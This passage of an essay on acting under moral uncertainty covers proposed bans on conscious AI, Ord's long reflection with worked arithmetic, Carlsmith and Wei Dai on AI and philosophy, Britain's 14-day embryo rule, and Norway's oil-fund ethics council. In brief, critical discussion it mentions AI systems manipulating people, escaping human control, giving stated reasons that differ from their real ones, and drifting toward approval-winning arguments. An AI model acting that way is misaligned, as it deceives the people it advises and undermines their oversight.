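The ban would apply to research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. It would clearly cover a laboratory that set out to build a conscious robot, but it might not cover a company training a larger chatbot if the company's managers sincerely believed that chatbots can't be conscious. The ban would therefore restrict people who take the possibility seriously more than those who don't, and it would give companies a reason not to investigate whether their systems could be conscious.

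*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* recommends halting or slowing deliberate attempts to build conscious AI, since the supposed benefits are speculative. This narrow measure would be easier to introduce than a ban on all AI research, but it would not prevent developers from building conscious AI by accident. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, give the example of Perceiver, an AI design that turned out to have some elements of a global workspace, though its developers had not intended this. According to one leading theory, a mind is conscious when such a workspace makes information available to many specialised processes at once.

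Butlin and Lappas oppose the moratorium partly because conscious AI might arise by accident, in which case people would need research that helps them recognise it and design useful systems that lack it. They would allow attempts to build conscious systems only if the work would do a lot to prevent mistreatment and the researchers took effective steps to limit suffering. They say organisations should proceed gradually, consult outside experts and keep dangerous technical details from irresponsible developers. In their view, an organisation that comes to believe it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause and not deploy it. These commitments are voluntary. Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a company that works on AI consciousness.

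Both sides, Metzinger included, want research on suffering, but they disagree about whether anyone should build possibly conscious systems as experiments. Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might itself create the first instances of it. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) raises the same problem, that researchers would have to learn which systems are conscious without harming the ones that are.

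### Whether anyone can draw the line

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, accuses Metzinger of a category error, the mistake of giving something a property that only another kind of thing can have, as in "the number two is blue". On Krzanowski's reading, Metzinger assumes that every conscious machine would suffer as people do, and bases a practical demand on imaginary machines.

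This misreads Metzinger's argument. He says that some conscious machines would be unable to suffer, and his argument requires only that others might. Krzanowski's objection to demands for action based on speculation is stronger, because a bare possibility of harm could justify banning almost anything. Krzanowski accepts the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, shares Metzinger's concern but thinks the ban would fail because of the uncertainty it is meant to deal with. Developers would have to separate systems that certainly aren't conscious from systems that might be, and experts disagree about where that line falls, even on whether current language models can be confidently ruled out. Nobody knows what an inspector should measure in a machine, so regulators couldn't easily settle for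 a rough line, as the law often does elsewhere. The time limit on embryo research, for example, can be checked by counting days.

McClelland proposes that developers instead avoid building AI with valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. He draws an analogy with sharks, which lack the cells needed to tell colours apart and so have no colour experiences, whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, an AI system without valenced states can't suffer, so nobody has to decide whether it is conscious.

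This is an improvement, because experiments can provide evidence about valence. McClelland mentions research that found "functional emotions" in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another study in which models made trade-offs involving states described to them as painful or pleasurable. But he warns that a model may only have learned to respond as if it had such states. If functional emotions count as valenced states, his rule might already forbid commercial chatbots.

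McClelland's plan to put off the question of which machines are conscious also depends on a disputed moral premise. He assumes that only beings with good or bad experiences matter for their own sake, but some philosophers think that all conscious beings do, and others think that consciousness has little to do with whether a being matters.

### Proposals since 2021

No government is known to have adopted the moratorium, and some later writers prefer narrower measures. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) calls the option of a global ban "fleeting and perhaps unrealistic" and suggests that well-chosen prohibitions might achieve most of the benefit. It also proposes a tax on creating or using AI systems with features that suggest they matter morally. Even these measures would be hard to enforce, because customers could switch to models that anyone can download and run without such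 protections. The tax would therefore probably require restrictions on those models too, and strict rules could create a black market.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) calls for the whole field to agree to pursue designs that are not conscious, and says this is the only viable way to prevent AI suffering. To know which designs qualify, engineers would need at least part of the theory of consciousness that Metzinger hoped researchers would develop during the ban.

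### The long reflection

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes three stages for humanity. In the first, people reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. In the second, which he calls the long reflection, they work out what kind of future would be best. In the third, they bring it about. The long reflection could last for centuries or more, but ordinary life would continue. Ord requires people to be confident enough about the broad direction before they take each irreversible step, even if philosophers haven't answered every question.

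The plan appeals to people who think that everyone alive today may share serious moral mistakes. If a world government had permanently fixed humanity's values in 1700, it would probably have approved of slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that anything like the long reflection will happen, but recommends it as an ideal to approximate.

The most obvious problem with the long reflection is that a single group could end it for everyone, for example by building a powerful AI system with fixed values. To prevent this, somebody would need power over every group able to do it for as long as the reflection lasted. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that this would take strong global control and could lead to stagnation. A government with that much power might also decide never to end the reflection, or to end it by declaring its own values correct.

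People would also have to agree on how to reflect. Wei Dai thinks this would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it works) convincing enough for everyone to accept. He also thinks morality is largely a status game, in which people adopt views that raise their standing but don't admit it. A long reflection would give people more time, but it wouldn't remove that motive.

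In the discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a reader with a philosophy degree pointed out that some philosophical traditions don't recognise each other's work as philosophy, and asked which tradition an AI philosopher should follow. Wei Dai hopes that a better understanding of what each tradition is doing will help settle this. He supposes that if that understanding doesn't come in time, AI developers will choose training texts to suit their own philosophical taste, and everyone else will have to hope they choose well.

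Ord's supporters can reply that people can agree not to do anything irreversible without agreeing about values. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both prefer to wait, since each can hope to persuade the other. But people who are certain they are right have the least reason to wait, and their irreversible decisions would worry everyone else most.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a right decision is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. Someone who decides now will be right 60% of the time. More study would raise that to 80%, but the delay would reduce the value of a right decision by a tenth.

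- Deciding now is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

Waiting is better, and would remain better unless the delay lost more than a quarter of the value. If the loss stayed at a tenth, waiting would be worthwhile only if the later decision were right at least 67% of the time.

Now suppose that another actor, such as a rival government, may decide first and would be right 50% of the time. If the chance of this is r, waiting is worth

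(1 − r) × 72 + r × 50 = 72 − 22r.

This falls below 60 once r passes 12/22, or about 55%. Small annual risks can add up to that. If the other actor has a 5% chance of deciding in any given year, the cumulative risk passes 55% in the sixteenth year. At 1% a year, it does so in the seventy-ninth. With the other figures unchanged, a thousand-year reflection would need an annual risk below about 0.08% to stay under that threshold.

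Even if a wrong decision would be terrible, there is a limit to the risk of being overtaken that people should accept, because the other actor's mistakes would be just as terrible. Suppose a wrong decision is worth −100 instead of 0, whoever makes it and whenever. Deciding now is then worth 20, waiting is worth 52 if nobody else acts, and the other actor's decision is worth 0 on average. The limit on r rises only to 62%, and it never passes two-thirds, however bad a wrong decision is.

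These results also apply to Metzinger's ban. If careful laboratories obey it and careless ones don't, the careless ones become more likely to build the first conscious machine. Butlin and Lappas express a similar concern when they say that strengthening responsible organisations and authorities is better than ignoring the risks. A voluntary ban might raise r, though one that nearly everyone obeys would reduce it.

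The 80% is the least certain number because nobody can measure how often philosophers are right about ethics, before or after further study. A patient who waits for a blood test, by contrast, knows roughly how reliable the result will be. If people spent decades deliberating with persuasive AI systems, they might become far more confident and still be right only 60% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 54, less than deciding at once.

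### Questions that can wait and questions that can't

Carlsmith thinks people can build safe advanced AI without first answering all the philosophical questions that matter for a good future. People already get such questions wrong all the time, and humanity carries on. He calls a philosophical mistake existential if it leads humanity permanently down the wrong path. Policy on settling space could involve such a mistake, but that policy might be able to wait.

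He suggests starting with AI systems that don't escape human control, and using them for work that doesn't depend on subtle philosophical judgment. It takes little philosophy to recognise that a system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. Those systems could then help people prepare for harder questions, for instance by building AI that reasons about ethics more like humans do, or by finding ways to enhance human thinking.

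Carlsmith worries that the question of what counts as manipulation can't be deferred, because people will be relying on advanced AI in the meantime. He thinks people would care a great deal, on reflection, about whether AI systems had manipulated them, and that systematic manipulation would be an existential catastrophe. Direct brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but whether emotional rhetoric is manipulative is much less clear. An AI system that can predict how people will respond to whatever it tells them will also face many cases that no parent, teacher or advertiser has faced.

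The system can't always ask people where the line is, because it may have too little time or the case may be too complicated for anyone to understand. The way it asks may also determine the answer. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a minister will ban shrimp farming if a briefing opens with the number of shrimp killed, but not if it opens with the number of jobs at stake. The adviser has to put one number first. If it asks the minister which order is fairer, the wording of that question may determine the answer too.

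In the calculation above, manipulation would reduce the accuracy of the later decision, perhaps to below 60%. Regulators could provide some protection without defining manipulation by limiting the length and speed of AI messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, such limits removed AI's advantage over elite debaters. But they would also keep out useful information, and a short message can still mislead.

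### When AI lags in philosophy

Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of good philosophy once it is advanced enough. Wei Dai objects that AI may surpass people in most fields while it is still bad at philosophy, and that by then it would probably be too late to pause. AI systems might already be designing their successors, and governments and companies might be unable to manage without AI.

He gives several reasons to expect philosophy to lag. Good philosophical writing is scarce and makes up a small share of AI's training text, and much of what is labelled philosophy is unhelpful. Developers can't quickly produce more good philosophy the way they can photograph more hands to improve an AI's pictures of hands. Nobody has a good explicit account of the principles involved, also.

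Apparent progress could make the problem worse. In the 2024 discussion of his post, Wei Dai observed that almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy, because it was so bad at it. If AI seemed to have improved much more than it really had, many more people might trust it, and it could be hard to change their minds. Employers might not screen out bad AI philosophers as they would bad AI mathematicians, because they can discover bad mathematics when the proofs fail, whereas bad philosophy may never fail so visibly.

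Wei Dai sees one narrow way to pause at that late stage, which is for the AI systems to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what this means for strategy. He expects them to lack that understanding by default, though it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy. He would rather pause AI development earlier and use the time to enhance human intelligence.

His objection is a good reason not to make a pause depend on someone noticing that AI philosophy is poor. Governments could instead agree in advance to pause when AI reaches an ability they can measure, such as designing its successors without human help. They would still have to enforce the agreement, and the risk that another actor decides first would matter as much as before.

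### Choosing what happens in the meantime

Putting off a decision leaves some default in place. Farms go on killing shrimp while a government postpones deciding whether shrimp can suffer. Likewise, if regulators postpone the same question about AI, companies go on building AI systems unless a moratorium stops them. Metzinger and the companies could both claim to be waiting for better philosophy, but they have chosen opposite defaults, and both defaults need a defence.

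People can't sensibly defer a decision they don't know they are making, and some defaults continue only because hardly anyone has noticed the question. *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Forethought's interview with Wei Dai, discusses what it calls "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody is aware of.

A provisional rule can be better than the existing default even while the philosophical question stays open. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that farmed shrimp can suffer. Making farms stun shrimp before slaughter would cost 2 units a year and, if shrimp do suffer, prevent 10 units of harm a year. If the question took ten years to settle, the rule would cost 20 units over that time, while doing nothing would cause an expected harm of 30. The government could introduce the rule now and repeal it if later research showed that shrimp feel nothing. But if the chance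 of suffering were only 15%, the expected harm would be 15, less than the rule's cost. The government therefore needs a reason to think the chance is above 20%, and reviewers who can't agree whether shrimp suffer may also disagree about that.

Reversible choices can also do permanent harm while they last. When a government lifts a ban on research, patients have still gone without the treatments it delayed. McClelland accepts that his rule might cause this kind of harm if advanced AI turned out to need valenced states. He puts the burden of proving that it does on critics, though AI companies would probably put the burden on him.

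Some steps are easier to reverse than others. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back. A company that retires a model can delete it or keep a copy. If the model might be conscious, keeping a copy is more cautious, because someone could run it again after people had learned more. But Butlin and Lappas consider the moral significance of temporarily switching off a conscious system an unsettled question.

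## Acting on moral advice nobody can verify: the Warnock committee

Governments sometimes have to decide moral questions before philosophers agree on them. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Britain in July 1978. IVF left doctors with embryos that nobody would transfer to a womb, and scientists wanted to study them. Whether that was wrong depended on what people owe to a human embryo a few days old, which no experiment could settle. In 1990 Britain adopted a rule, still in force in 2026, that lets researchers study an embryo for up to 14 days. The Warnock committee, which proposed the rule, admitted that it could not prove its moral conclusions.

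### The members and the evidence

The government set up the inquiry in July 1982, amid growing unease about IVF in the newspapers. According to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*, officials wanted a chairman from outside medicine and science and chose the philosopher Mary Warnock. The other 15 members included two obstetricians, a neurologist, a part-time judge, a professor of theology and two social workers. Doctors and scientists were in the minority. Warnock recalled in 2017 that the committee depended heavily on two people for the biology: one of its members, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, and a scientifically trained civil servant.

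The committee invited evidence from as many points of view as it could find. The Chief Rabbi, the Catholic bishops, the UK Islamic Mission, the National Abortion Campaign and the Science Fiction Foundation contributed, and members of the public sent 695 letters and submissions. But *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee never published this evidence or made clear how it had affected the recommendations.

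The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) begins by saying that its members didn't want to dictate morals to the public and doubted that their own feelings, even if they all felt the same, would be a credible basis for law. They therefore promised to argue for their positions and give due weight to opposing arguments, while accepting that matters of ultimate value are "not susceptible of proof". They also denied that adding up benefits and harms could settle the matter, because a procedure might be unacceptable whatever good it did. The evidence showed them that nearly everyone wanted some limit, although people disagreed about where it should be.

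### Why 14 days

The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo, rather than when a person comes into existence, because it thought the second question looked factual but really mixed facts with moral judgements. Its members agreed that a human embryo should have a special status and some protection in law. Most also thought that research with important benefits could override this protection, provided that the researchers had a licence and could not do the work in some other way.

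The committee then had to decide how long a researcher could keep an embryo alive. The organisations that gave evidence had suggested a wide range of limits.

| Who suggested the limit | Days after fertilisation | What happens at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups that the report doesn't name | 6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb |
| Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians | 11–13 | Implantation ends |
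| British Medical Association | 14 | The primitive streak is about to form |
| Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | 17 | Early neural development begins |
| People who thought only pain mattered | 22–23, less a few days for safety | The neural tube, which becomes the spinal cord, begins to close |

The primitive streak is a heap of cells that appears on about the fifteenth day at one end of the disc from which the embryo develops. Occasionally two streaks form in one disc, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise. The committee treated the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual, and recommended that research stop just before it, at fourteen days. Those who wanted research to stop at the end of implantation favoured a limit close to this.

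This argument takes up only a few sentences of the report and is hard to reconcile with a passage shortly before it. There the committee says that development is continuous and that no part of it matters more than another, so there is no single biological stage at which research must stop. It says a precise decision was needed anyway to calm public anxiety.

In a 1985 introduction to the report, quoted by CMDA, an American association of Christian doctors and dentists, Warnock wrote that the law had to set a clear limit and that the exact number of days was not the point. In her 2017 account she said that 14 was arbitrary in the sense that it could have been a slightly different number, though the committee hadn't chosen it at random. She preferred a number of days to a stage of development because a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could otherwise claim that it was developing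 unusually slowly. Each case would then need an expert investigation, whereas "everyone can count up to 14" and anyone can examine a laboratory's records.

### The members who disagreed

The report includes three signed dissents, one about surrogacy and two about embryo research. Three members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, would have banned embryo research completely. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The committee therefore favoured some research by 13 to 3. It favoured research on specially created embryos by only 9 to 7, assuming that everyone who signed neither dissent supported it.

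Carriline, Marshall and Walker agreed with their colleagues that science cannot discover when a person begins. They thought this should be decided in the light of moral principles. They argued that an embryo deserved protection even before it became a person, because it would develop into one in the right environment, while a sperm or an egg alone never would. They thought it wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it, even to relieve infertility or advance knowledge.

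Their opponents' best reply is that an embryo in a dish has no such potential unless somebody transfers it to a womb. The dissenters could answer that it lacks a future only because people have decided to deny it one, and that this decision is what they object to. So the two sides disagree about whether an embryo's potential depends on what people intend to do with it. A person can understand the biology and take either side. The 14-day limit doesn't resolve the objection for someone who accepts the dissenters' argument, because the embryo has the same potential on the first day as on the fifteenth.

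The dissenters also predicted that if the law allowed research on spare embryos, doctors would be tempted to produce more than they needed. They expected pressure to grow to create embryos for research and to relax the time limit. They noted that some people were already asking for more than 14 days.

### Six years from report to law

Parliament reacted with hostility to the committee's report in 1984. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how this hostility drove scientists to organise a campaign for embryo research. In 1985, the MP Enoch Powell nearly succeeded in banning it.

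Powell abhorred embryo research but approved of preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), testing an embryo for inherited disease before transferring it to the womb. His position split opponents of the research. Campaigners began to emphasise that PGD would need embryo research, and Powell demanded evidence that anyone was working on PGD. Such work increased from 1986. Five days before the House of Commons voted in 1990, a team led by Robert Winston at the Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after PGD. Winston later said this had decisively changed opinion in Parliament.

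If he was right, MPs were swayed by evidence of medical benefit, which they could check. They had learned nothing new about what an embryo is owed. The evidence gave them a reason to change their minds if they were weighing the benefits of research against a limited kind of respect for the embryo, but not if they thought the research wrong whatever its benefits.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory beyond the limit. It also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the licensing body the committee had called its most urgent recommendation. The committee had wanted a lay chairman, many lay members, inspectors to visit laboratories, and an annual report to Parliament on current research. Applicants would have to explain why they needed human embryos, roughly how many they would use, and how many days they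 would keep them.

The HFEA explains that, under the Act, researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. To enforce the rule when the streak appears before day 14, an inspector needs to know what a primitive streak looks like.

At 94, Warnock said in an interview that BioEdge excerpted that the proposals got through Parliament only because they set a definite cut-off in days. She said a limit based on a stage of development would have failed.

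### The charge that the line is arbitrary

People who think embryos deserve little or no protection have criticised the rule from the other side. BioNews' *Podcast review* reports that the philosopher John Harris supports a later limit and considers 14 days a very arbitrary place to draw the line. Some people think moral status depends on abilities such as feeling pain, which an embryo at 14 days doesn't have. They will think the law has blocked useful research without protecting anyone.

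The argument from twinning is also weak. The possibility that one embryo will become two doesn't show that there isn't already one embryo. A gardener can cut some plants in half and grow two from the pieces, but there was a single plant beforehand. Even if individuality does begin with the streak, a further argument is needed to show that an embryo starts to matter more at that point. BMJ's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) calls the rule a "clever fudge" and suggests that most of the committee saw the twinning argument as a convenient way to justify it. The paper still argues for keeping the limit, on the grounds that it is hard to see how anyone could improve on the committee's reasoning in a society with so many opinions about embryos.

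Gradualists, who think an embryo acquires moral status little by little, can defend a limit somewhere in the first weeks. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes gradualism as plausible and close to most people's intuitions. But gradualism gives no reason to prefer the fourteenth day to the twelfth or the seventeenth, and hardly any moral theory does. The 14-day limit is easier to defend as a compromise between people with different theories. Opponents of the research got a criminal offence for breaking the limit and official recognition that embryos have a special status, and scientists got permission to continue.

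Many laws draw lines in this way. Legislators can set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour without having found a moral difference between driving at 70 and at 71. But this comparison only helps against objections to the exact number. Somebody who thinks the research kills human beings objects to any limit that allows it.

### The limit since 2016

For its first 26 years the rule had little effect on what scientists could do. Warnock pointed out that before 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days. *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* records that researchers reached 12 to 13 days that year, and destroyed an embryo at 13 days to comply with the law. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*, scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law and no longer because of technical limits. Many scientists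 think they could learn about miscarriage and congenital disorders by studying embryos for longer.

Warnock was persuaded that even two or three more days would be valuable. She still wanted to keep the limit for now, and admitted her reasons were political. Opponents of the research had always predicted a slippery slope, and they could now say that the limit had survived only because nobody had been able to reach it. She feared that an attempt to change it would put everything gained since 1990 at risk.

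In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the ban on culturing embryos beyond 14 days from its guidelines for scientists, according to Science Focus. National laws still applied. In 2024 the HFEA announced that it wanted Parliament to extend the British limit. The proposed limit is 28 days, according to BioNews. Parliament has not made the change, and PoliticsHome reports that the government has not formally responded even to the wider reforms the HFEA proposed in 2023.

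The Nuffield Council, a British body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, has been reviewing the rule since early 2025, looking at the science and the ethics in turn. In *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), it announced that more than 100 members of the public would meet to discuss the options. The Council's report is due in the autumn, according to HFEA papers (2026). In June the House of Lords debated whether fertility law was still adequate, on a motion from Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA (Hansard, 2026).

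Other countries have copied the 14-day limit, and *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017) counts over a dozen with such a limit in law. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Warnock's committee had split almost as evenly on that question. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch law keeps the 14-day maximum.

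The dissenters' prediction has therefore been partly right. Pressure to extend the limit grew once scientists had something to gain, but Britain has not extended it in the 36 years since the Act.

### What the rule's survival shows

The legal scholar Emma Cave writes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the report has "stood the test of time". It has, in the sense that people have gone on living under its recommendations. The rule's durability shows that people accepted it, but not that it is morally correct.

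A mistaken limit could easily have lasted as long, and laws that allowed slavery lasted much longer. If embryos matter as much as children do, nothing that has happened in British laboratories since 1990 would have revealed it, and embryos can't complain. If they don't matter at all, the limit has kept people from learning things, and that loss is also hard to see. Suppose someone began with even odds that the limit was right, and thought that a correct limit had an 80% chance of surviving for 36 years and a mistaken one a 75% chance. The limit's survival should raise their confidence in it only to 52%.

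Even the acceptance is less impressive than it looks, because for most of that time the limit banned only what scientists were unable to do anyway. The years since 2016 are a better test of that acceptance.

The committee had also chosen its rule partly because people would accept it. *A bioethics for all seasons* uses Warnock's report to illustrate a tension between finding the right answer and making a case that will change policy. Training an AI system to win approval can likewise push it towards arguments that people will accept, whether or not they are right. The committee did at least say it was trying to calm public anxiety, so readers could discount its arguments accordingly.

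### Which of these features AI advice could have

Britain was able to act without settling the moral question because the committee published its reasons and its members' disagreements, elected representatives made the choice, inspectors could check whether scientists obeyed the law, and Parliament could change it later. Some of these arrangements would work just as well if the advice came from an AI system.

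The easiest part of the Warnock committee's approach to carry over to AI is its use of rules that inspectors can check. A laboratory's records show whether it has kept an embryo for 15 days, even though nobody can verify whether the embryo matters. An AI system advising on shrimp farming could recommend that farms stun shrimp before slaughter, and an inspector could check the equipment without knowing whether shrimp suffer. If the system instead recommended that farms "avoid unnecessary suffering", the inspector would have to answer that question first. Rules about machine consciousness can't yet work this way, because of the measurement problem that McClelland raised.

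AI systems can also publish reasons, and at greater length than any committee. But a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its conclusion, and the suspicion about the twinning argument suggests the same can be true of a committee's. A government could ask for more than the Warnock committee supplied, and publish the instructions the system received, the material it consulted, and how many drafts people rejected before choosing the final one. Readers will judge a report differently if they know it was the most persuasive of 100 drafts.

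Dissent is harder to reproduce. A model can write an excellent minority report on request, which would help readers see what the main report had passed over. But the signatures of Carriline, Marshall and Walker also showed that three people had heard the same evidence, argued with their colleagues for two years and remained unconvinced, and a model's report wouldn't show that. Using several models may not help much, since models from rival companies often agree more closely than people do. The dissenters would probably have to be people with different convictions and access to everything the system had used.

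Parliament can vote on advice from any source, but debating it takes time. Warnock's committee took two years to produce one report, and MPs, churches, patients and scientists then argued about it for six more. An AI system could produce a report of that length every few minutes. Elected representatives could debate very few of these reports as thoroughly, and if they relied on the same system to summarise the arguments, their vote would be a much weaker check on its advice.

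They might also distrust the source. Warnock thought Parliament would never have permitted IVF or stem-cell research if the ideas had come from scientists alone, because people suspected scientists of putting knowledge before morality. It took an independent committee with many lay members to overcome that suspicion. People would be similarly suspicious of advice from an AI company's product, most of all about whether AI systems themselves deserve moral concern.

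Parliament could revise a rule based on AI advice, just as it can revise the 1990 Act, but the long delay in revisiting the 14-day limit suggests that it may not use this power when reopening the subject is politically risky. A law could include a date on which it lapses unless Parliament renews it. That would force a new debate, but it would reduce the stability that Warnock valued, and it could not restore whatever people had already destroyed under the old rule.

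## A research ethics commission, a wealth fund and Shariah boards

Parliament could have ignored the Warnock committee. Other moral advisers have had more power over the people they advise. In the 1970s a US commission on medical research gave advice that a minister could reject only by publishing reasons. Norway's Council on Ethics told the central bank which companies the state oil fund should stop investing in, and the bank usually agreed. An Islamic bank must obey its Shariah board, the scholars who judge whether its products comply with Islamic law, but the bank also appoints and pays these scholars.

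### Eleven commissioners who agreed on cases

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease progressed. The commissioners had to say when experiments on people are acceptable, especially on those who can't easily refuse, such as children and prisoners. They sent their recommendations to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who had 60 days to publish each one for comment and another 180 to decide whether to act on it. A secretary who decided not to act had to publish the reasons.

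This made the advice hard to set aside quietly but didn't guarantee that it would take effect. The department issued rules on fetal research within months of the Commission's 1975 report. It didn't issue rules on research with children until 1983, and it never completed its rules on research with people in psychiatric institutions.

Outsiders expected the Commission's five scientists to quarrel with its six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the Commission for several years, reports in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that the members never split along those lines and nearly always came close to agreement, even on details.

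They managed this by comparing one difficult kind of case at a time with easier ones. To decide whether researchers may take blood from a healthy five-year-old, for instance, they could compare it with a routine check-up, which hardly anyone minds, and with deliberately infecting the child, which nearly everyone condemns.

The members disagreed when they explained their conclusions. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. In Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He thinks they were more certain of their judgements about cases than of any principle, and that the principles mainly served to reconcile those judgements with each member's other beliefs.

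He may overstate the contrast. Congress had also asked the Commission to identify basic principles, and *The Belmont Report* names three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Experts wrote papers to help the members choose them, which fill the report's two-volume appendix. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who defends an ethics based on principles, says the Commission struggled with them from 1974 onwards. So the members shared some principles, but these were general enough for a Catholic and a humanist to accept for different reasons.

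### Truth or shared background

When people with different principles agree on an answer, the variety of their principles adds much support only if they used those principles to reach it. In that case, a mistake in Catholic doctrine wouldn't explain why the humanists agreed. On Toulmin's account, the commission's members agreed first and found their principles afterwards, so the variety adds little support.

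The members did react to cases in similar ways. Toulmin trusts these reactions, which he attributes to moral perceptions that all reflective people can have. Shared background could explain the similarity equally well. The commissioners were all Americans of the 1970s, most had professional careers, and the same department had appointed them. They also read the same papers and talked to each other for years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for correlated judges, the 11 commissioners would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

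An earlier case suggests that background matters a lot. In the 1940s, researchers infected prisoners at Stateville penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test drugs. A committee appointed by the state's governor reported in 1948 that the experiments were ethically ideal. In 1976 the National Commission recommended strict limits on research in prisons. Unless something relevant changed in between, at least one of these bodies was wrong. Comparing hard cases with clear ones can't correct such errors, because any mistake about the clear cases carries over to the hard ones.

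Whether people agree also depends on the subject. Toulmin blames the deadlock in public argument about abortion on people's insistence on absolute rights. But people disagree about particular abortions too. His commissioners may have agreed so often because educated Americans already thought alike on most of the questions before them. The law professor David Louisell dissented on fetal research, the question closest to abortion.

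A better test would be to have each member write down what their principles imply before anyone discusses the case, or to put the same cases to separate panels in several countries. Shared background would then explain less of any agreement. The agreement was still useful to the department, because people who would never agree on principles could accept the same rule about blood samples.

### How Norway's council reached its advice

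Norway invests its oil and gas revenue abroad through a state fund, which owned shares in about 7,200 companies at the end of 2025. The government set up the Council on Ethics in 2004. In 2025 its five members included a former head of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, an ecologist and a specialist in the law of war. Until November of that year, most cases went through these steps:

1. Parliament and the finance ministry set the criteria. Some concern products, such as tobacco and certain weapons, and others concern conduct, such as serious human rights abuses or severe environmental damage.
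2. The Council searched the fund's portfolio for companies that might meet a criterion, using news monitoring, tips and its own investigations.
3. It questioned the company and, in conduct cases, sent it a draft recommendation to comment on.
4. It advised Norges Bank, the central bank, to exclude the company or place it under observation.
5. The Bank's board decided. It could also keep the shares and use its influence as an owner.
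6. The Bank published its decision and the Council published its advice at the same time.

Politicians had already decided whether making cigarettes is wrong, so the Council did not have to. Conduct cases took more judgement. In July 2025 the Council advised excluding Bank Hapoalim, an Israeli bank that had issued guarantees for apartment projects in West Bank settlements. An inspector could confirm that the guarantees existed and that Israeli law required them, but it is harder to say whether a bank that issues them "contributes" to a violation of international law. To interpret that word, the Council relied on two earlier committees' reports, which Parliament had endorsed.

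According to the *Introduction* to the Council on Ethics' annual report, 115 companies remained excluded from the fund on the Council's advice at the end of 2025. The Bank had excluded another 65 over coal without asking the Council. In a letter from the summer of 2025, the Council counted 132 exclusions on its advice since 2004 (reprinted in Council on Ethics, 2026). The fund has readmitted some of those companies.

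The Bank usually did what the Council advised. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* shows that the Bank excluded 88 companies and placed 16 under observation, as the Council had recommended. In seven cases it chose observation when the Council had advised exclusion, and in ten it engaged with the company when the Council had advised exclusion or observation. It departed from the advice in 17 of 121 cases, or about one in seven. The rate was probably higher for conduct cases alone, since the product criteria leave little room for disagreement.

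Two of these departures became public in May 2025, when the Bank kept its shares in the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32. The finance ministry, which made the final decisions before 2015, also sometimes rejected the advice it received. In 2013 it rejected advice to exclude the oil company Repsol over its activities in an Amazonian tribe's territory, as The Nordic Page's *Norway's Council on Ethics Confronts with Finance Ministry over Repsol* (2013) reported.

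### Parliament suspends the advice

In August 2025 the Bank announced that it had excluded Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, after the Council found that Israeli forces were using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The US State Department said it was "very troubled". The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the decision would become a template. In Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), he said the rules could have led to a sale of technology shares worth up to $230 billion.

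On 4 November Parliament asked the government to review the ethical rules and voted to suspend the procedure in the meantime. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) describes the temporary rules, which took effect on 7 November. The criteria stayed the same, but the Council may no longer recommend exclusion or observation. Instead, it sends the Bank confidential risk assessments. The Bank may no longer exclude companies on ethical grounds or place them under observation. It can talk to them, vote at their meetings, or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate.

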